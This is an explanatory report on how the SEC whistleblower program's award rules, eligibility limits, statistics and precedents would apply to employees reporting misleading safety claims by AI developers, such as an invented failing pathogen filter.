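The SEC normally pays the full 30% of what it collects if that award would be $5 million or less, which means collections of up to about $16.7 million. This default doesn't apply if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, delayed her report unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also pay less if she gave only limited help.

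For larger awards, the SEC weighs how important the whistleblower's information was, how much she helped the investigators, how strongly it wants to deter such violations, and whether she used the company's internal channels. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because of late reporting and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who spends a year urging managers to correct a false statement before she reports it to the SEC therefore risks a smaller award, although the SEC can consider a good reason for the delay. The SEC is not allowed to reduce a percentage just because the award would be very large.

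Danger to the public can affect the award percentage. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* says the SEC may consider "dangers to investors or others" from the violation, including the potential harm and the number of people affected. A whistleblower who reports a false claim about a pathogen filter could therefore receive a higher percentage than one who reports a false claim about sales.

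### Who at an AI company could earn an award

| Person | Could this person earn an award? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher | Usually | The SEC may regard her job as compliance |
| In-house lawyer | Rarely | Privilege and duties to the client |
| Compliance officer | Only under an exception | Often a 120-day wait |
| Executive | Sometimes | He heard about the problem from others, or caused it |
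| Contracted evaluator | Usually | The developer may have hired the firm to check compliance |
| US government tester | Unclear | Federal ethics rules |
| UK government tester | No | The rules bar employees of foreign governments |

The rules exclude people whose main job is compliance or internal audit, because the company gives them information so that they can deal with violations. A researcher whose job is to try to get past the filter is probably not in this group. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a colleague who checks that each team has followed the company's safety framework, because SB 53 has made those frameworks binding and her job now looks a lot like legal compliance.

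An officer or director can't base an award claim on allegations that someone else brought to him, or on facts he learned through the company's system for handling possible violations. A chief scientist who watches the filter fail can report it at once, but if he reads about it in a complaint from the anonymous channel, he needs an exception. SB 53's quarterly reviews will put more executives in this position.

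Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-16 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, when the SEC calculates an executive's award, it also ignores any money the company pays if the company's liability rests substantially on conduct that he directed, planned or initiated. If he ordered staff to publish the false figure for the filter, he may get nothing, even if the company pays a very large penalty.

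People in these excluded roles can qualify in three situations. Under the best-known exception, a compliance officer becomes eligible 120 days after she gives the information to her supervisor, the audit committee, the chief legal officer or the chief compliance officer. If they already knew about it when she received it, the 120 days start that day. She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by deleting test logs, or that reporting is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

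The exception for urgent cases covers only financial injury. To use it, a compliance officer who fears that next week's release could start a pandemic must also expect the release to cost the company or its shareholders a lot of money. That expectation is reasonable for a pandemic, but harder to defend for a model that gives modest help with poisons. The exclusions affect only awards, so she can report to the SEC immediately and still have Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation.

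In-house lawyers can't use the 120-day exception for privileged information or anything they learned while representing the company. They can claim an award for such information only if the rules on lawyers' conduct allow them to disclose it. An engineer can't use what a lawyer said in a privileged meeting about the filter, but she can still report her own test result.

Only individuals can be whistleblowers, so an evaluation firm cannot win an award. One of its testers can, unless the developer hired the firm to do compliance or internal audit work or to investigate possible violations of law. The auditors whom developers promised the White House may well fall into one of these categories.

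eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms* bars staff of the SEC, the Justice Department, certain financial regulators and law enforcement organizations. The Commerce Department, home of the US testing center, is not on the list. But a federal tester who claimed millions of dollars for a result she saw at work would run into ethics rules against using nonpublic information for private gain. The SEC might also argue that reporting was already her duty. At the UK AI Security Institute her position would be clearer, because the rules bar all employees of foreign governments.

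### The same failed filter with and without a false statement

All the figures in these two examples are invented. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that its pathogen filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. The engineer knows that a simple trick defeats it nine times out of ten, and she reports the contradiction to the SEC. The SEC brings a case for misleading safety claims, and the company pays a $60 million penalty. The total available for awards is then

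10% × $60 million = $6 million to 30% × $60 million = $18 million.

All the successful whistleblowers in the case share this total. If the SEC sets it at 20%, or $12 million, and decides the engineer's evidence was worth twice as much as a contractor's, she gets $8 million and the contractor gets $4 million. If the company had paid only $900,000, neither would get anything.

Suppose another developer has the same model with the same broken filter, posing the same danger to the public, but has told investors plainly that the filter often fails. An engineer there sends the SEC equally good evidence. The developer has not misled investors, so there is no penalty and she gets no award. She would also get no award if the company had never said anything about the filter and no SEC rule required it to.

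### Do the awards create good incentives?

The main argument for awards is that whistleblowers take large personal risks. When the SEC amended its rules in 2020, it acknowledged that they often risk their careers and reputations. A rough calculation, with invented numbers except for pay, shows how far an award might compensate an Anthropic engineer who earns the median of about $557,000 a year. If reporting gives her a 50% chance of losing two years' pay, her expected loss is $557,000. A 5% chance of a $12 million award is worth $600,000, but only about $450,000 if she has to wait six years and discounts the money by 5% a year. Her lawyer would probably also take a share. An award may therefore not justify the risk unless her evidence is strong, though a retaliation claim could recover some of the lost pay.

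Awards also help the SEC get evidence it could not easily find by itself. Its investigators can read a prospectus, but they may not know which test logs to ask for or how to interpret a score. An engineer can tell them, and the rules reward her for continuing to help.

The awards encourage employees to look for false statements rather than for danger. If an employee knows about a slightly exaggerated claim and a far more dangerous flaw that the company has never discussed, she has a financial reason to pursue the exaggerated claim. She may also be tempted to present a disagreement about safety as fraud. The SEC can deny an award to anyone who knowingly lies to it and permanently bar people who make three frivolous claims, which discourages made-up reports but doesn't direct employees' attention to the worst danger.

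Awards also do little to reward prevention. If the engineer persuades the company's lawyers to correct the 99% figure before the company publishes it, investors are never misled and she earns nothing. The SEC can act before the share price falls, but large losses probably make a large penalty more likely. The payment comes long after the release that worried her. Jacobin's *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said the program presents "perverse incentives".

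Companies have long worried that awards will lead employees to bypass internal channels, and some whistleblower lawyers do recommend this. KKC's *SEC Whistleblower Program*, a law firm's guide, strongly advises against internal hotlines on the grounds that they are designed to protect the company. For a safety problem, bypassing the company could be dangerous, since the SEC can't repair a faulty pathogen filter that an engineer's colleagues might fix in an afternoon.

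In its original rules, the SEC (2011) refused to require employees to report internally first, but it added incentives for doing so. If an employee reports through the company's internal procedures and then sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the date of her internal report. That can put her ahead of a colleague who wrote to the SEC in the meantime. If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, she gets credit for those findings too. Using internal channels can also raise the percentage she is awarded.

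These rules seem to work reasonably well, since most award recipients in the program's early years had reported internally first. But the 120 days protect only a whistleblower's place in line for an award and not her job, as Paul Somers learned, so waiting until day 119 could be a mistake even if she gets the money.

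## What the SEC's whistleblower program has produced

The SEC's whistleblower program has awarded roughly $2.4 billion since 2011. Few tips lead to an award, and a handful of very large awards account for much of the money. No publicly known award has been for reporting a danger from AI.

### Tips and awards since 2011

The program awarded about $562 million to 106 people in its first ten fiscal years. It slightly exceeded that total in fiscal 2021 alone (the year ending September 30, 2021), according to Willkie's *SEC reports record-breaking year for its whistleblower program* (2021).

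| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awarded | People | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 12,210 | $564 million | 108 | $5.2 million |
| 2022 | 12,322 | $229 million | 103 | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | 18,354 | almost $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | — | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

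The award figures for 2022 come from Legal Dive, and the tip figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Arnold & Porter's *Top Five Takeaways From SEC's Annual Whistleblower* (2022). Most of the later figures are the SEC's own, but the award figures for 2026 come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the report that the agency released on November 16.

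The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports 444 award recipients to that point. The next two years bring the total to 557, although the agency counts a person twice if they win two awards.

Part of the growth in tips came from two people, who sent nearly 7,000 in fiscal 2023, more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* points out that, without theirs, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, fewer than in 2022. The two therefore accounted for most of the "record surge" that newspapers reported in 2023. Tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000 in 2025, which looks like more genuine growth.

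### The denials of late 2025

The SEC decided 24 award claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025) and denied them all. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* found only one other first quarter since 2016 without an award, and reported that advocates feared the government had become unwilling to pay.

A run of 24 denials is unusual but not astonishing. About 15% of the people whose claims the SEC decided in fiscal 2025 won something. If each claim had that chance independently, the probability of 24 denials in a row would be

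0.85^24 ≈ 2%.

The claims were probably not independent, because several people often apply over the same case and lose for the same reason. The federal government was also shut down for the first six weeks of the quarter, and the SEC worked with a skeleton staff.

The advocates' fears did not come true over the rest of the year. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counted more than $88 million awarded to 25 people by August 10, plus two orders that did not state the amount. By September 30 the totals had risen to more than $158 million and 65 people, so the SEC made well over half of the year's awards in the last seven weeks of the year. Figures from December, or even August, can easily give the wrong impression of the program.

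The 2025 figures also included an early sign of the recovery. SEC staff recommended 82 awards in preliminary decisions that year, more than the 48 that became final.

### Smaller awards, fewer cases and fewer staff

The average award fell from $8.8 million in fiscal 2023 to less than $1.3 million in 2025, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical whistleblower receives because a few awards are very large. One person received $279 million in 2023 for information about Ericsson, the Swedish telecom company. Without that award, that year's average would have been about $4.8 million. Three people received nearly 90% of the money that Wang had counted by August 2026, and 14 others received less than $500,000 each.

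The totals in Wang's article work out to an average of about $3.3 million per person, more than double the average for 2025, although the headline calls the average a historic low. The median had fallen, but only when the largest awards were left out.

Much of the commentary on the program has this slant because it comes from people who represent whistleblowers for a share of their awards. Stephen Kohn, who told Wang that the SEC's small awards and "overly technical denials" are self-defeating, is a partner in a whistleblower law firm and chairs an advocacy group that the firm's lawyers founded. Smoak called the agency "more stingy" in an article about a year in which its awards had more than doubled. Claimants' lawyers are also sometimes too optimistic, since they need clients to believe that reporting can pay. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, now works for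 a whistleblower law firm, and in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) he saw "reason for cautious optimism".

There are better reasons for pessimism than the size of recent awards. Awards usually come from cases the SEC brought years earlier, so the cases it brings now limit what it can pay later. It filed 22% fewer actions in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion, of which a court treated $235 million as already satisfied by another case. That leaves $860 million. If every dollar qualified and the SEC collected all of it, awards from its own actions would total

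10% × $860 million = $86 million to 30% × $860 million = $258 million.

The real sum will be much lower, because many cases involve no whistleblower and many defendants can't pay. A single settlement with a listed AI developer could raise it considerably.

The SEC has also lost staff. Outten & Golden (2026), another firm that represents whistleblowers, says the agency's headcount fell 17% during fiscal 2025. It attributes the figure to the SEC's whistleblower report, which doesn't mention it. It is unclear how many people left the whistleblower office itself. In September 2024 the office had 18 attorneys besides its managers, and it received 396 applications for awards that year. The 2025 report no longer gives the equivalent figures.

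### What are the odds for one tip?

The simplest way to estimate the chance of an award is to divide the number of people who received one by the number of tips in the same year. For 2025 this gives about 1 in 560. Other ways of counting give very different answers.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awards in 2025 and tips in 2025 | 48 ÷ 27,000 | 1 in 560 |
| The same, without the two repeat filers | 48 ÷ 15,000 | 1 in 310 |
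| Awards in 2026 and tips in 2020 | 65 ÷ 6,911 | 1 in 110 |
| Awards in 2025 and people whose claims the SEC decided that year | 48 ÷ (48 + 275) | 1 in 7 |

Almost nobody who reports in 2025 can receive an award in 2025, so dividing one year's awards by the same year's tips compares different groups of people. When tips are rising, this makes the odds of an award look worse than they are. Comparing 2026 awards with 2020 tips allows for a six-year delay, but that figure is a guess, and some people who reported in 2020 will still be waiting. The last row has a different problem because it covers only people who applied after the SEC had won a case worth more than $1 million, and most tips never lead to such a case.

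Many tips could never have earned an award. Some are complaints about a bad investment or a rude broker, and others describe a scam whose organizers have already spent the money. Even a tip that interests the staff may not lead to an enforcement action. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 investigations without bringing a case, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

An engineer whose test log contradicts a sentence in their company's prospectus probably has a better chance of an award than the average tipster. About 62% of the people who received awards in fiscal 2024 were insiders. The SEC doesn't publish the share of tips that come from insiders, but it seems likely to be well under half, because many tips come from investors and victims of scams. If so, insiders' tips succeed more often than other people's.

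The SEC's records also suggest that whistleblowers benefit from reporting early. Of the 47 award recipients in fiscal 2024, 27 had caused the agency to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed to one already open. When the two kinds of whistleblower share an award, the one who reported first can receive much more. In that year's largest award, about $98 million, the person whose tip started the investigations received $82 million, and someone who came forward later received $16 million.

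Even so, a 5% chance of an award, the figure assumed earlier for an Anthropic engineer, would be high for an ordinary tip. It is reasonable only for someone with unusually good evidence.

### Years of waiting

Ericsson settled with the US authorities in December 2019, after an investigation that had taken years. The SEC announced the $279 million award almost three and a half years later, in May 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) reported that whistleblowers commonly wait several years and hear little in the meantime, and that the program's staff and budget had not grown with the number of tips.

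Nobody outside the agency can calculate a reliable average. To protect whistleblowers, the SEC removes the name of the case and usually the percentage from the orders it publishes. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), issued in April, omits both, as is typical. Without the name of the case, a reader can't tell when the investigation began or ended. A bill from Senators Grassley and Warren would require an initial decision within about a year in most cases, but Congress has not passed it.

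Whistleblowers can also wait for payment after the SEC grants an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million, nearly three times what it awarded that year, because it was paying awards from earlier years. The fund that pays them still held $318 million at the end of the year, so a lack of money does not explain the delays.

Some whistleblowers wait and get very little. John McPherson and John Barr separately exposed a $1 billion fraud at Life Partners, a Texas company that sold interests in other people's life insurance policies, and spent years helping the SEC. The company then went bankrupt, and the bankruptcy court returned about $1 billion to investors. The SEC ruled that the two men could not claim a share of that money, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2024. The same could happen to an employee of an AI startup that collapses once the truth about its safeguards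 comes out.

### How retaliation complaints end

Most whistleblowers care more about protection from retaliation than about awards, and the record on protection is discouraging. OSHA can dismiss a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, or find that it has merit and order the company to pay or reinstate the employee. The employee can also settle with the company or withdraw the complaint.

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of decisions. Employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative law judge. He blamed officials for reading the statute too narrowly and sometimes applying the wrong burden of proof. Congress and the courts have since corrected some of these problems, for instance by covering employees of subsidiaries, so an engineer today may have better odds than Moberly found.

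OSHA's later statistics nevertheless show a similar pattern. In a typical year, the agency finds merit in only a handful of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismisses far more. Most of the others end in settlement or withdrawal.

Merit findings alone understate how often employees get some relief. A company with a weak defense has good reason to settle before OSHA rules against it, so many of the strongest complaints never produce a finding. Settlements range from a large payment to a neutral reference. Withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some employees give up while others take their case to federal court, as Trevor Murray did.

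A few employees recover large sums. In 2022 OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to pay more than $22 million to a manager it had fired after he raised concerns about suspected fraud. The sum included lost bonuses and future pay, which would also matter at an AI developer.

The SEC can also bring retaliation cases itself, but it had brought only five by September 2024. By then it had brought 32 cases, 11 of them in fiscal 2024, over agreements and other conduct that discourage people from contacting it. An unlawful severance agreement is easy to prove from its text, while a retaliation case usually depends on why a manager made a decision.

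A retaliation complaint that fails may still benefit shareholders, even though it doesn't help an employee who has lost her job. In a 2017 study, Jaron Wilde, an accounting professor, used OSHA's records to identify companies whose employees had complained of retaliation after reporting financial misconduct. He found that these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts than similar companies, for at least two years.

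### Does paying whistleblowers work?

By late 2023, the SEC had recovered more than $6 billion in cases involving whistleblowers, about three times what the program had awarded. But the agency would have won some of those cases anyway, and many award recipients only helped with investigations already under way. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of the payments themselves.

Some of the best evidence on whistleblower rewards comes from the False Claims Act, a much older law under which a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and usually keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared employees' lawsuits under this act when whistleblowers could expect larger or smaller rewards. With larger rewards, employees filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them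 for longer, and a larger share ended with the government joining the case or with a settlement. This suggests that the extra suits were not mostly worthless, since the government would presumably have dropped worthless suits quickly.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) had found something similar in 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can therefore often sue under the False Claims Act, and 14% in other industries. The comparison is simple, and health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large. The study also shows why employees might want to be paid for reporting fraud. Of the employees identified by name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly.

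Berger and Lee studied the SEC program itself in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Dodd-Frank applied to every listed company at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. They used companies whose shares were owned by the pension funds of states that already had false claims laws. Employees of those companies might already have been able to earn a reward for exposing fraud on the fund, so the SEC's awards changed less there. Compared with those companies, the others became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank.

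These are relative reductions. If, hypothetically, 5% of companies would otherwise have committed fraud, a 20% reduction would bring that to 4%. The researchers had to estimate fraud from accounting data and known cases, since nobody can observe all of it. Still, because the financial crisis affected both groups, the design addresses the most obvious objection, that fraud fell everywhere after the crisis.

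It is less clear whether the same would happen with safety claims. Accounting fraud leaves invoices and ledgers, and executives know that a clerk can recognize it. Whether a statement about a pathogen filter is misleading depends on what a test measured and how the company described the test. If executives think the SEC can't understand such a dispute, they will worry less about an employee seeking an award.

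Rewards may also discourage some people from reporting. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel asked a large sample of workers how they would respond to different kinds of misconduct and legal incentives. When people already felt a strong moral duty to report, offering a reward was sometimes unnecessary or even counterproductive. A researcher who fears a pandemic might feel such a duty, and might not want colleagues to think she was after the money. But the survey questions were hypothetical, and she can report without applying for an award.

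### Alexander Platt's criticism

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, accepts that tips can be valuable but criticizes how the system selects them. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), he argued that the program has handed much of the finding and screening of cases to private lawyers, who work with little public oversight. Using records he obtained from the government, he found that a small group of lawyers who handle many claims, including former SEC officials, have won a disproportionate share of the money.

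Bloomberg reporters reached a similar conclusion in 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times, they found that firms employing three former SEC officials had won more than $420 million for their clients. The newspaper also described a $20 million award to someone whose information, according to the SEC, was mostly known already. Another $14 million went to Carson Block, the head of Muddy Waters, although SEC staff had found that he did not qualify.

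Platt's figures don't prove favoritism. A former official's clients might win more often even if the SEC treated every tip alike, because experienced lawyers can choose the most promising clients and know how to present a complicated fraud so that an investigator keeps reading. But the agency hides so much about each award that outsiders can't test that explanation either.

Under either explanation, a good lawyer probably improves an AI researcher's chances, but may decline a case that is technically difficult, unlikely to end in a large penalty, or both. A researcher reporting a small developer with a very dangerous model could therefore struggle to find a lawyer.

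### Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp

The closest precedents for an AI safety complaint come from people at social media companies who reported a technical danger to the SEC and described it as a fraud on investors.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal and sent the SEC at least eight complaints through a nonprofit law group. The complaints compared Facebook's public statements with its own research on subjects such as teenagers' mental health, human trafficking and political violence. For example, Facebook often said that its systems found more than 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but according to an estimate in an internal document, the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site.

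Both numbers could be true, because one is a share of what Facebook removed and the other is a share of everything users posted. Haugen's complaint made a standard half-truth argument and supported it with documents. Facebook said she had misrepresented its research.

The SEC has announced no case against Facebook over Haugen's complaints in the five years since she filed them. It may have doubted that the research she disclosed was material to investors. Facebook's shares fell about 5% the day after she appeared on television, but its services were also down for six hours that day, and other technology shares fell too. Her complaints had much more influence outside the SEC. Congress held hearings, and in 2023 more than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to children.

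Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, ran security at Twitter until it fired him in January 2022. That summer he told the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that Twitter had deceived its shareholders and regulators about serious security weaknesses. He alleged that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software and that thousands of employees had access to sensitive systems. Twitter called his account false and said it had fired him for poor performance.

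The SEC has not announced a case over these allegations either. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $54.20 a share, well above the market price a few months earlier. Shareholders who held on until the sale received that price, so it would have been difficult to argue that Twitter's silence about its servers had cost them money. If Zatko was right, the security problems were as dangerous to users after the sale as before it.

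Attaullah Baig alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and reported the company to the SEC in late 2024. Meta says that he performed poorly and that OSHA dismissed his retaliation complaint before he took it to federal court. The SEC has not announced a case based on his report.

All three whistleblowers held senior or specialized jobs, had expert knowledge and presented their concerns as securities violations, as a lawyer would advise an AI researcher to do. None of their complaints has publicly led to an SEC penalty, though the SEC could still be investigating one of these companies.

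### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The SEC can act when a company misleads investors about a physical danger. Its best-known case of this kind concerns Boeing.

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A flight control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing soon concluded internally that the system posed a safety problem and began to redesign it. But in a November press release, it emphasized possible mistakes by the pilots and maintenance crew and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

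A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Six weeks later Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through when regulators certified the plane. By then, according to the SEC, the company had found documents suggesting it had not told the regulators some important facts about MCAS.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case closely resembles the problem of the failing pathogen filter. Engineers knew of a specific technical danger, the company reassured the public in general terms, and the SEC treated the difference as a fraud on investors.

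The SEC charged Boeing with negligence, so it did not have to show that the company had lied on purpose. It brought the charge under a part of the Securities Act that covers the sale of securities, and shareholders can't sue under that part. The agency may therefore be able to charge a developer that has just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic has, over an honest but careless statement about safety.

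The SEC has not said whether a whistleblower helped in the Boeing case. If one did, the penalties could support an award of about $20 million to $60 million. But the agency acted almost four years after the first crash, and the deaths had made the danger obvious, including to investors. It would be harder for the SEC to act on an engineer's report about a filter that has not yet failed in public.

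In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security after Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into US government agencies. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds praised its passwords and access controls on its website while its own staff were describing serious weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed the claim about the website to continue. In November 2025, under Chairman Paul Atkins, the SEC dropped the case. The ruling suggests that a false statement about technical safeguards can be securities fraud, but the current SEC does not seem eager to pursue such claims.

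### Has any AI safety complaint succeeded?

By early December 2026 the SEC had announced no enforcement action against a frontier developer over a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard or a misleading claim about either. The complaint about OpenAI's departure agreements is the best-known report by AI safety whistleblowers to the agency, and it has not led to a publicly known case. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors around the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, but no charges have followed.

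The SEC's AI cases so far concern companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Neither penalty was large enough to qualify for a whistleblower award.

The SEC conceals which cases produced whistleblower awards, but it publishes a list of the cases large enough for one. Unless a case about AI safety appears on that list, nobody can have won an award for such a case. An investigation could still be under way, since an employee's tip from 2024 would not be unusually old.
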